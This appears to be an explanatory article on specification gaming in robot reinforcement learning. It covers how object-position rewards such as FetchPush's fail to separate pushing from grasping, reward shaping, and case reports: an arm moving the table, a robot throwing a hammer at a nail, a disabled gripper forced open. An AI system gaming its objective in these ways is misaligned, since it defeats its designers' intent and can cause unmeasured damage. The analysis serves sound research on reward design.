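# Indirect shortcuts in robot manipulation: moving the table, striking the object and exploiting contact errors

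## How robots are rewarded for where an object ends up

An indirect shortcut in robot manipulation is a way of getting an object to the rewarded position without the grasp or other handling that the task's designer intended. A robot that should pick up a block may instead push it, hit it or, in one reported case, move the table it stands on. These shortcuts arise in reinforcement learning, which trains a robot by trial and error against a numerical score, usually when the score depends only on where the object ends up. Robotics researchers have good reasons for scoring a robot this way.

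### Policy, episode and reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In recent work the policy is nearly always a neural network. The observation may be a list of positions and speeds or a camera image, and the action may be a small movement of the hand. The policy runs for a limited number of time steps, called an episode, and then the scene is reset for the next episode. At each step the robot receives a reward, which is a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the sum of these rewards, called the return, rises on average. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor slightly below 1, so that early reward counts for a little more than late reward. In this plain form of the method, a designer can express what the robot should do only through the reward and the choice of training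 environment.

Learning like this takes a great many attempts. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a technical report from OpenAI, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to push a block. The training took 4.75 million time steps, equivalent to about 53 hours of continuous movement at the arm's control rate. They used the physics engine MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how bodies move under gravity, motor forces and the contact forces between bodies that touch.

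Roboticists classify manipulation by the kind of contact it involves. In prehensile manipulation, or grasping, the robot holds the object with a gripper or suction, and the object moves with the hand, as *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (2025) notes. In non-prehensile manipulation, the robot moves the object without holding it, for example by pushing, dragging or toppling it. *DART* (2026) also includes throwing, rolling and sliding. Non-prehensile manipulation is an established field, useful for objects that are hard to grasp and for crowded workspaces. A push is therefore an error only if someone wanted the robot to move the object another way.

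### The standing example: FetchPush

In FetchPush, a task that Plappert and colleagues published in 2018, a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper has to move a box to a target point on a tabletop. The designers locked the fingers shut to prevent grasping. They report that the arm usually learns a mixture of pushing and rolling.

The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, gives the details in the Farama Foundation's *Push* documentation. The policy issues a command 25 times a second. Each command consists of four numbers: three shift the gripper along the axes of the room, and the fourth, which would open or close the fingers, has no effect here. The policy observes 25 numbers about the gripper and the block, such as their positions, their speeds and the block's rotation. None of the 25 describes the table. The software measures the positions of block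 and target alike in global coordinates, that is, from a fixed origin in the room and not from the tabletop. At the start of an episode the block lies at a height of 0.42 m, at least 0.1 m from the gripper in the horizontal plane, and the target appears at a random spot at the same height. (A stray sentence in the documentation allows for targets in mid-air, which does not fit the fixed height.)

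The reward at each step is:

- 0 if the distance between block and target is less than 0.05 m
- −1 otherwise

An episode always lasts 50 steps, or two seconds, even if the block reaches the target sooner. A policy that never touches the block gets a total reward of −50. One that brings the block within range after 20 steps and leaves it there gets −20, and one that takes 40 steps gets −40, so the reward favors speed as well as accuracy.

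This is a sparse reward, meaning it changes only when the goal is met. The same software offers a distance-based, or dense, version in which the reward is the negative distance between block and target, so it rises with every centimetre of progress. A block 20 cm away earns −0.2, and a block 10 cm away earns −0.1. Both versions are object-state rewards because they depend only on the object's position, not on what the robot did to put it there. According to the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the function that computes the reward takes the goal the robot achieved (in FetchPush, the three coordinates of the block), the desired goal, and a container called "info" for anything else the designer wants to count.

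A scripted success check, separate from the reward, decides whether an episode counts as solved. In FetchPush, both use the same measurement, but the task's designers choose the threshold. An earlier, 2017 version of the task counted pushing as successful if the block finished within 7 cm of the target, and sliding if the puck finished within 20 cm. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the tasks have nearly the same name.

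Two related tasks have the same reward formula but are meant to be solved in different ways. In FetchSlide, the target is out of the arm's reach on a long, slippery table, so the arm is supposed to strike a puck and let it slide, according to the Farama Foundation's *Slide* documentation. In FetchPickAndPlace, the fingers can open and close, and the designers want the arm to grasp the box and carry it to a target, which may be on the table or in the air above it according to the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* documentation.

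### Learning from misses

With a sparse reward, an untrained arm moving at random will hardly ever leave the block within 5 cm of the target, and an episode of fifty −1s gives the algorithm no way to tell better actions from worse ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a remedy that made such tasks practical. The algorithm stores each episode twice, first with its original goal and then with a different one, such as the place where the block came to rest. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, so the failed episode now contains a success from which the policy can learn. The paper compares this to a hockey player learning from a shot that missed the net on the right but would have scored had the net stood further to the right. The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not the physics. It does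 require an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from data that its current policy would not have produced. The best variant replayed each step with four or eight goals taken from positions that the object reached later in the same episode. With hindsight replay, the algorithm solved all three test tasks (pushing, sliding and pick-and-place) almost perfectly, whereas without it, it solved none. The method needs a reward that software can easily recompute for any goal, and a reward based on the object's position meets that requirement. Such a reward also allows any position the block reaches to count as a success in hindsight, whatever moved it there.

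### Why researchers like these rewards

Convenience is a large part of why designers reward robots for where an object ends up. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so computing the reward takes one subtraction and one comparison. On a physical robot, the position has to be measured first (Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it from the robot's head camera). In both cases, the same formula works for a box, a puck or a mug.

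The alternative is to design a reward by hand, which is laborious. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work on stacking one brick on another that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms. They also tried simpler distance-based rewards on their own three tasks and could not solve any of them, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, presumably because a push in the wrong direction was penalized more than doing nothing. Distance-based, or dense, rewards did better in the 2018 results. Hindsight replay worked best with sparse rewards but also learned from dense ones, and the algorithm without hindsight replay generally found dense rewards easier to learn from. The claim that sparse rewards train better therefore holds for only one family of methods, and only in some of its experiments.

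Another advantage of rewarding the outcome is that it does not prescribe a solution. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that hand-designed rewards are no use where nobody knows beforehand what admissible behaviour looks like. Plappert and colleagues similarly note that distance-based rewards bias the policy towards one strategy. For example, it may be better to grip an object properly before turning it, but a reward for every degree of rotation favours turning it immediately. A sparse reward leaves the arm free to find the better order, but also to find an order or movement that the designer would have ruled out if anyone had thought of it.

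These habits have continued since 2017. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, list many recent robotics papers that reward only task completion. This makes credit assignment hard, they write, because the algorithm must work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward that came only at the end. The practice has carried over to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *PolicyTrim* (2026) finds that all work on VLAs with GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same task, uses binary success rewards. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with a reward of −1 per step, 0 on success at the end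 and a large penalty on failure. They chose this reward because it can apply to "essentially any task".

A sparse reward need not be an object-state reward, however. Amin and colleagues used a reward that depends on a label for the whole episode, which they describe as human feedback. A person who watches an episode can fail a robot for shoving the furniture, which a test on a block's coordinates cannot do. Automated judges fall in between. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot has succeeded, based on the first frame of the episode, one selected later frame and a picture of what success looks like. The images show almost none of the movement between the two frames, but they do show the arm, and its position can mislead the model. In a small diagnostic test on closing a faucet, the model recognised only 20%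 of genuine successes when the arm was far from where an expert's arm would have been, and all of them when it was close. A judge of this kind may therefore reject a good solution because it looks unusual, a fault that FetchPush's simple distance test does not have.

### Specification gaming and three questions

The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples, which is also an indirect shortcut, comes from the brick-stacking work with the five-term cost. The designers wanted a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. The arm earned the reward without stacking the bricks, by flipping the red one over so that its bottom face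 was on top.

The two terms do not always apply to the same behaviour. An arm in FetchPickAndPlace that pushes the box to a target on the table has taken an indirect shortcut, because the designers meant it to grasp the box. Whether this is also gaming depends on why they wanted it to grasp. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped brick to the celebrated Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, and say that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. They add that the same loophole can be a sign of a capable algorithm to someone testing learning algorithms and a failure to someone who needs the bricks stacked.

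With no general test available, it helps to put the same three questions to every case.

Flipping the brick did not achieve what the designer wanted. Pushing the box did if the designer wanted the box in a certain place, but not if the purpose was to train a robot that can pick things up. Judging this requires evidence of the designer's intention from somewhere other than the reward, such as a task description or a complaint from the people who ran the experiment.

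A robot can push an object firmly in the real world as well as in MuJoCo, though friction may differ. Other solutions depend on errors in the simulator, like the simulated walker described by Krakovna and colleagues that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The only sure way to find out whether a solution works on a physical robot is to try it, and such trials tend to be small. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a real Fetch robot, it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts because of small errors in the estimated position of the box. After they retrained the policy with about 1 cm of random noise in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Since even an intended grasp needed some correction before it transferred well, a failed transfer is weak evidence that a policy was exploiting the simulator.

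The FetchPush reward doesn't account for disturbance to the table or other objects on it, or for wear on the gripper, unless a designer adds terms for them. These side effects have no lasting effect during training because the simulator resets the whole scene every two seconds. But if a kitchen robot gets a cup to the right spot by dragging the tablecloth, anything else it moves stays moved.

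## Why a reward on object position cannot tell a push from a grasp

A kitchen robot that drags the tablecloth receives the same reward as one that lifts the cup, provided the cup passes through the same positions at the same times. This holds for every learning algorithm because the reward depends only on the cup's position.

### The equal-return argument

We can split the state of the simulated world into x, the state of the object (such as the block's three coordinates), and y, everything else (the arm's joints, the fingers, the table and any other objects). An object-state reward r(x) depends only on x.

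Now run one policy for many episodes and count how many steps, on average, the world spends in each possible transition, with later steps weighted by the discount factor. Theorists call this set of counts an occupancy measure. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the expected return of a policy is the sum, over all transitions, of the count multiplied by the reward. If the reward depends only on x, all transitions that leave the object in the same state carry the same reward, and their counts add together:

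J = Σ m(x) · r(x)

Here J is the expected return and m(x) is the discounted number of steps the object spends in state x. Two policies with the same m(x) have the same J. Policies that produce the same distribution of object trajectories have the same m(x), so they also have the same J, whether the arm gripped the block, nudged it or moved the table under it.

In practice, a push and a grasp rarely move the block along the same path, because a grasp usually lifts it. The path hardly matters under FetchPush's sparse reward, since the return depends only on how many steps the block spends more than 5 cm from the target. Whether the block slides to the target in 12 steps or is lifted and carried there in 12 steps, the return is −12 if it then stays there. The dense reward does depend on the path and is slightly higher for the push. When the block is on the table 20 cm from its target, the reward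 is −0.200 per step, but 10 cm above that spot it is −0.224, because the straight-line distance is longer.

Ties also occur in rewards that researchers have used. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) analyses a reward with separate terms for pushing and grasping. With a single object in the scene, a policy that grasped it after many successful pushes scored exactly the same as one that grasped it straight away. The paper's revised reward uses the discount factor to favour the more direct policy.

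### What breaks the tie

Exact ties are unusual, because one behaviour is normally quicker or more reliable. An example with invented numbers shows how much such a difference can matter under a FetchPush-style reward of −1 per step, if the fingers are free to move and the target is on the table.

| | Push | Grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the target | 12 | 25 |
| Success rate | 95% | 90% |
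| Return on success | −12 | −25 |
| Return on failure | −50 | −50 |
| Expected return | −13.9 | −27.5 |

The expected return is 0.95 × (−12) + 0.05 × (−50) = −13.9 for the push and 0.90 × (−25) + 0.10 × (−50) = −27.5 for the grasp. Grasping would become the better policy only if pushing carried an extra penalty of more than 13.6 per episode.

The margin is large enough that even a grasp that never failed would score lower than the push, at −25. For the grasp to score higher, it would have to finish in 9 steps or fewer at its 90% success rate, or the push would have to fail more than 40% of the time. Discounting by the factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used narrows the gap to about 9.2 over 50 steps. A designer could also penalize each step of pushing. An extra penalty of 1, which doubles the ordinary penalty per step, would bring the push to −27.8, just below the grasp, assuming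 that a failed push goes on for the whole episode.

The margin depends on the reward as well as on the two behaviours. Suppose the robot gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no cost per step, as is common in training VLAs. Speed then no longer counts, and the push is worth 0.95 and the grasp 0.90, a gap of 0.05. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), which trained a VLA with such an outcome reward, observes that grasping and pushing "yield equivalent rewards upon successful completion". The robot can still come to favour one of them because it succeeds more often or because the robot found it first in training.

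Random exploration probably finds a push more easily than a grasp. An arm that moves at random will sometimes bump the block, and some bumps will leave it near the target. To carry the block, the arm has to lower its open fingers around it, close them and keep them closed while it moves, and a sparse reward gives no credit for completing only part of that sequence. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train any pick-and-place policy with targets in the air until they started half of the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that training worked without these starting states if the target was sometimes on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task with targets in the air and no episodes that began with the box in the gripper, and hindsight replay on its own always failed. Pushing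 cannot solve this task, so these experiments measure how hard it is to find a grasp and do not compare grasping with pushing. But if an arm can already get most of the available reward by pushing, it has even less chance of discovering the grasp.

*SimpleVLA-RL* reports an extreme case of the same difficulty. It applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained VLA that had seen no demonstrations of five test tasks. Every attempt failed and received zero reward, so the success rate stayed at 0% throughout training.

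### A distance has two ends

So far the target has stood still, but the reward depends on the distance between the object and the target, and a robot can shorten that distance by moving either one. Which of them it can move depends on the reference frame, the coordinate system in which the designer defined each position.

Let t be the table's position in the room and u the block's position on the table, so the block's position in the room is t + u. If the designer fixes the target at a point g in the room, the block's distance from the target is |t + u − g|. When the table slides by d and carries the block with it, t changes by d and u stays the same. The distance changes exactly as it would if the arm had pushed the block by d across a stationary table. If the block is 20 cm short of the target, sliding the table 16 cm in the right direction leaves the block 4 cm away, which FetchPush would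 count as a success.

If the designer instead fixes the target at a point v on the table, the target's position in the room is t + v. The distance becomes |(t + u) − (t + v)| = |u − v|, and t cancels. Sliding the table then doesn't change the distance, as long as the block does not slip. A sharp jerk or a tilt could still shift the block relative to the tabletop and change the distance.

Using the table's frame can also create a shortcut in a different task, where the arm has to bring its own hand, at position h, to a target on or above the table. The robot's base is fixed to the room, so moving the table does not move the hand. The arm can therefore reduce the distance, |h − t − v|, by dragging the table, and the target with it, towards the hand. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, repeats a secondhand account of an arm that met its target in roughly this way.

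| What the reward measures | Target fixed to the room | Target fixed to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Block resting on the table | Sliding the table moves the block towards or away from the target | Sliding the table changes nothing unless the block slips |
| The robot's hand | Sliding the table changes nothing | Sliding the table moves the target towards or away from the hand |

FetchPush uses room coordinates, so if its simulated table could move, the robot could earn reward by moving the table. No coordinate frame prevents such shortcuts in every task. The reward depends on the distance between two points, and a designer has to ask what each point is attached to and whether the robot can move that thing. For example, if a mobile robot's target is a spot 30 cm in front of its base, the robot can put the target on the block by driving up to the block.

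### Why a hint does not remove the shortcut

Reward shaping can go wrong. Here it would mean keeping the object-state reward and adding a small reward for behaviour on the way to a grasp, such as getting the fingers around the block. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

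Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot goes from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse: no other form of added term carries this guarantee for every environment and every task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that other forms can still be safe under additional assumptions.

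The main result follows from summing the discounted hints over an episode of T steps. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. In a task without end, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which the robot's actions don't affect. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true whatever the physics of the environment. Klassen adds that the shift is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

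In the push-versus-grasp example, suppose the designer sets the potential to 10 when the fingers hold the block and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the arm gains 10 for gripping the block and loses 10 for releasing it. The grasp is therefore still worth −27.5 and the push −13.9, and both values would be the same with a potential of 100.

Such a hint can still change how learning proceeds. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. A potential for holding the block therefore works like an optimistic first guess about grasping, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the result concerns learners that store their estimates in a table and does not automatically carry over to neural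 networks. A network may settle on a grasp because of the hint and never find the higher-reward push, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The hint may not speed up learning much either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginally faster learning on a humanoid robot.

Short episodes need extra care because the potential of the last state has not faded away after 50 steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that this leftover term depends on the policy's last state, so the optimal policy can change. In the example, suppose the potential for holding the block is 20 and every successful grasp ends with the block still in the gripper. The grasping policy then keeps an average of 18 and rises to −9.5, ahead of the push, because the hint now acts as a bonus for holding the block at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness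 of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the potential to zero in every terminal state, which restores the guarantee and makes the push optimal again.

To make the grasp optimal, a designer therefore has to change something more basic than the hints. The designer can change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for pushing of more than 13.6 per episode, or change the physical task. Andrychowicz and colleagues placed their pick-and-place targets 10 to 45 cm high "in order to force the robot to grasp (and not just push)". At that height, the push in the example scores −50, which is 22.5 less than the grasp. The designer can also restrict the set of policies the robot may use. FetchPush uses such a restriction to exclude grasping instead, by locking the robot's fingers.

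### Shortcuts and poor local optima

Some strange behaviours are poor local optima rather than shortcuts in this sense. They earn less reward than the intended behaviour, but training does not escape them. Irpan says this failure is much more common than reward hacking, which he calls the exception. One of his examples is a run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forward, ended up moving along on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward had earned more reward than standing still, that a backflip then earned a little more, and that the robot could then learn to move while lying down more easily than it could learn to get up and run.

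The two failures can look alike on video, but a designer can tell them apart by running the intended behaviour, perhaps with a script or a person at the controls, and comparing its return with the trained policy's under the same reward. If the scripted grasp gets −27.5 and the trained policy gets −13.9 by pushing, the policy has found a better solution to the stated problem. If the trained policy gets −45, training has failed to find a good solution. The arms that learned not to touch the box in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments with distance-based rewards look like the second kind of failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise does not count training on an imperfect reward as reward hacking merely because the results fall short of the best possible.

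Always pushing can be the best policy or a poor local optimum, depending on the task. Suppose half of the targets are on the table and half are in the air, and that grasping performs equally well on both. A policy that always pushes then averages −31.95, which is worse than the −27.5 of a policy that always grasps. The best policy pushes to targets on the table, grasps for those in the air and averages −20.7. Adding targets in the air therefore gives the robot a reason to learn grasping, but no reason to grasp when a push would work.

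A poor local optimum and a shortcut need different remedies. Better exploration, a few demonstrations or a potential-based shaping reward may get a policy out of a poor local optimum. But better exploration can also make shortcuts more likely. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

### Has the designer permitted every means?

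One could argue that pushing the block is not a fault, because the designer specified only where it should end up and so allowed any way of getting it there. *SimpleVLA-RL* takes largely this view of a policy that learned to push where its demonstrations had shown grasping, and credits the sparse reward with allowing "unanticipated yet effective solutions". A designer who chose an outcome reward to allow such solutions has little reason to object when a robot finds one.

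The objection is right that the learning algorithm did its job. It is weaker as a claim about what the designer wanted, because a reward rarely describes that fully. Plappert and colleagues wanted a grasp in FetchPickAndPlace, but their reward depends only on the object's location. Taken literally, the objection would also make it acceptable for the robot to knock over the table, and most designers who left the table out of the reward did so because it never occurred to them that the robot would move it.

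*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) also gives a formal reason not to treat an omitted term as harmless. It calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Suppose the designer's true reward subtracts 20 for each episode of pushing, perhaps for scratches on the table, and the training reward omits this penalty. Switching from grasp to push raises the training return by 13.6 but lowers the true return by 6.4, from −27.5 to −33.9, so the training reward is hackable. The paper finds that leaving terms out usually does not produce an unhackable reward. If the robot may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards that both distinguish between policies can be unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way.

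Limiting the choice of policies makes the condition easier to meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For nearly any finite set of policies, every true reward has at least one stand-in that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently, for instance by treating some of them as equal. A reward on the block's position need not be one of these stand-ins, and in the example it isn't, even with only two policies to choose from.

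Whether the push was permitted therefore depends on whether the designer sees a drawback to pushing that the reward leaves out, and how much that drawback matters. In the example, the grasp takes 13 more steps, about half a second at FetchPush's control rate, and is five percentage points less reliable. If the designer would still choose the grasp, because the next task needs the block in the gripper or because pushing scratches the table, then the reward leaves out part of the task. Otherwise, the designer has no reason to object to the push.

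## Case reports: moved tables, thrown hammers and a forced-open gripper

At least some designers have objected to what their robots learned. The sources for the early cases are thin: one sentence in a catalogue, two anecdotes in a blog post and a paragraph in a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms.

### A catalogue of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, first author of the DeepMind article on specification gaming, launched a public catalogue of such behaviour in April 2018 with the blog post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several existing lists, invited readers to submit more examples through a form, and included only "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 examples.

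An entry usually consists of a short description, the original source, a video if there is one, and sometimes the name of whoever passed the example on. Peter Vamplew helped to write the descriptions, so the wording may not come from the people who ran the experiment. Some details seem to have changed. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the catalogue, the 1998 bicycle agent circles its goal, but in the passage Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm say it circled its starting point. The entry on the flipped Lego brick describes a reward for raising the bottom face above a threshold, while the DeepMind article describes a reward for the height itself. Such details are needed to work out why a behaviour earned reward, so an entry is decent evidence that somebody reported a behaviour but much weaker evidence of how it came about.

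The robot entries also include failures in which success was misjudged. In a 2019 entry, an arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, and a trained image classifier judged whether it had succeeded. The arm moved in a peculiar way that made the classifier report success with certainty, although the robot had not solved the task. This differs from an indirect shortcut, which does produce the rewarded position.

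### The table that carried the block

The entry "Block moving" describes an arm in FetchPush that was trained with hindsight replay to slide a block to a target on a table. The arm reached the goal "by moving the table itself". *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the report to "Chopra, 2018" and cites issue 920, a public note to the maintainers, in the GitHub repository of Gym, the OpenAI software library that then contained the Fetch tasks. Matthew Rahtz, later a co-author of the DeepMind article, passed the example on. This account is based on the catalogue entry, which has no video and doesn't give the success rate, the number of training runs or how far the table moved.

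The phrase "a target position on a table" could mean a spot fixed to the tabletop or one fixed in the room. If the target had been fixed to the tabletop, sliding the table would not have helped the arm, for the reason given in the previous section. The Farama Foundation's documentation suggests that the target was fixed in the room. The software sets the target by adding a random offset of up to 15 cm along each horizontal axis to the gripper's starting position. This calculation doesn't use the table's position, so the target stays where it is in the room if the table moves.

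That documentation covers later versions of the task, while Chopra's report was about version 0. The version history starts at version 1 and lists no change to the table, so it does not show whether or when the maintainers dealt with the problem. But the catalogue's description makes sense only if version 0 also fixed the target to the room and left the table free to move.

According to the same documentation, the block and target both start inside a square 30 cm wide, so they are never more than about 42 cm apart at the start. The reward tolerates an error of 5 cm, so the arm would have needed to slide the table at most about 37 cm. The policy does not observe the table, but it would not need to, because the block's coordinates show how far the table has moved as long as the block does not slip.

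Hindsight replay, the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, may have helped the arm learn this. If the arm jolted the table by accident early in training and the block ended up 10 cm from where it started, the method would have counted the jolt as a success. This is a guess. Testing it would require a comparison with another learning algorithm in the same scene, which the catalogue entry does not include.

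The designers of FetchPush locked the gripper's fingers, so they never expected the arm to grasp the block. The documentation gives pushing the block as the purpose of the task, but the arm moved the table instead. This would satisfy someone who only wanted the block at certain coordinates in the room. But if the target is a place on the table, as the catalogue's wording suggests, moving the table brought the block no closer to it.

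The reported behaviour doesn't require a simulator error, since a real arm can shove a light table. The catalogue doesn't give the simulated table's mass or friction, so it is unclear whether this arm could have shoved a real one. OpenAI wrote in *Ingredients for robotics research*, its announcement of the Fetch tasks, that the tasks use models of real robots and "require the agent to solve realistic tasks". A table that slides too easily would be a defect by that standard. FetchPush has only one block on the table, but in a furnished room the same shove would have the side effect of moving everything else on the table.

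The catalogue also includes a similar case from a video game. A neural network playing pinball brought the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch. Pinball machines register a "tilt" and penalize players who shake them too hard. This penalty did not stop the network, because its nudges were too gentle to trigger a tilt.

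### The table that fell over

The second table story comes from Irpan, who heard it from a friend. The friend was training a simulated arm to reach towards a point above a table. The software defined that point relative to the table, and nothing anchored the table to the floor. The arm learned to slam the table hard enough to knock it over. The target fell with the table and, in Irpan's words, "just so happened to fall next to the end of the arm".

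A policy can learn to rely on a lucky fall if the simulator puts the table back in exactly the same place for every episode and computes the same fall for the same blow. A policy that finds the right blow by chance can then repeat it indefinitely. The trick would be harder to repeat if the table's starting position varied from one episode to the next. Irpan does not describe this part of the set-up.

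This case is easily confused with Chopra's, in which the table carried the block towards the target. Here, the table carried the target towards the hand. Fixing the table to the floor would have prevented both shortcuts.

The friend's reward was for the position of the hand and involved no object, so this is an indirect shortcut only in a loose sense. It is also the clearest failure among the early cases, because it is hard to think of a purpose for which a hand beside an overturned table would do as well as a hand above an upright one. A physical arm could knock a table over, but it would risk damaging itself, and a real table would not land in the same spot every time. As Irpan describes it, the reward did not penalize damaging the arm or knocking over the table.

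### The punched nail and the thrown hammer

Irpan also repeats a story from a researcher's talk. A simulated robot hand was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and the reward measured how far the nail had gone into the hole. The robot left the hammer alone and punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researchers added a reward term for picking up the hammer and retrained the policy, after which the robot picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

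Both behaviours fit the rewards as Irpan describes them. The first reward depended only on the nail, so a fist was as good as a hammer. The story does not include the formula for the added term. If it was a single bonus for lifting the hammer, the robot lost nothing by letting go afterwards. If it was a bonus for every step with the hammer in hand, the robot lost the remaining bonuses by throwing it, and could gain overall only if the throw drove the nail in faster or deeper by enough to make up for the loss. In either case, the new term got the robot to pick up the hammer but not to swing it at the nail.

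The researchers changed the reward and trained again, which is good evidence that they wanted the hand to use a tool. Neither policy did so in the ordinary way, though the punch might have been acceptable if the only goal were to drive in one nail.

It is unclear how either policy would perform on a physical robot. Punching nails would probably wear out a real hand quickly, and a simulator leaves out that wear unless someone models it. A throw depends on exactly when the fingers let go, so a small error in the simulated grip could make a real hammer miss the nail by a wide margin. A thrown hammer also endangers whatever is behind the nail, and the reward did not measure that danger.

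Irpan writes that the stories are "all secondhand accounts". Irpan had seen no videos of the behaviours but found none of them implausible, having often struggled with reinforcement learning. In a note at the top of the post, Irpan asks readers who want to cite an example to cite the paper it came from. The table and hammer stories have no paper attached, and Irpan names neither the friend nor the speaker. The stories illustrate how a reward can go wrong, but they are weak evidence.

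### The gripper that was forced open

The case of the disabled gripper is better sourced. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on several mailing lists for first-hand stories about evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by copying them, altering the copies at random and selecting among the results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone who contributed a selected story became a co-author, so the people who had seen the behaviour put their names to the account.

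One anecdote concerns work by Ecarlat and colleagues with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for many solutions that differ in ways the researcher has chosen beforehand, rather than one best solution as most optimization methods do. For example, a robot designer might divide the possible combinations of height and weight into cells and look for the fastest robot in each. The algorithm repeatedly makes a small change to a stored solution, tests the result, and keeps it if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

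Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a large collection of controllers (programs that drive the arm) that could together move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the search produced controllers that shifted the box, gripped it and even tossed it into a nearby basket. The researchers then ran another experiment with the gripper disabled so that it could not open or close, and they expected little more than clumsy pushing.

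Lehman and colleagues show in a series of pictures how one controller grasped the box even though its gripper was disabled. The arm began with its gripper closed and pushed the box towards its base. It then moved the gripper close to the base and swept it quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart, and they clamped onto the box. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions, almost as if the gripper worked normally.

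The catalogue cites Ecarlat's 2015 paper for this case, but Lehman and colleagues place it in a follow-up to that work. Readers of the 2015 paper may therefore find only the experiments with the working gripper.

MAP-Elites stores a controller for moving the box somewhere new, rather than maximizing reward in the usual sense. It therefore keeps an awkward trick that reaches new positions, even if an easy push would work for most others. A policy trained on FetchPush's reward has no such incentive to vary its methods, and if pushing already reaches every target, it may never find the forced grasp. The case is good evidence that the movement was possible in that set-up, but poor evidence that reinforcement learning with a reward on the box's position would lead an arm to it.

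FetchPush also relies on closed fingers to rule out grasping, which works only if the fingers stay closed when something hits them.

Whether the forced grasp counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The experimenters wanted to know what an arm could do without grasping, so it spoiled their experiment, but an engineer whose robot had a jammed gripper might welcome it. The same collection includes a six-legged robot that researchers used MAP-Elites to prepare for damage. They asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, assuming that none existed, and the search produced one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk as a solution that exceeded expectations and the forced gripper as a bug that evolution exposed. In both cases the search got round a handicap the researchers had imposed, and the different labels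 largely reflect what the researchers had hoped to learn.

Whether a physical gripper would open the same way depends on how it is locked. A hard knock might force open fingers that a motor holds shut with limited force, while a mechanical lock might hold or break. Repeated blows would also wear the fingers, and the search as described did not penalize that wear.

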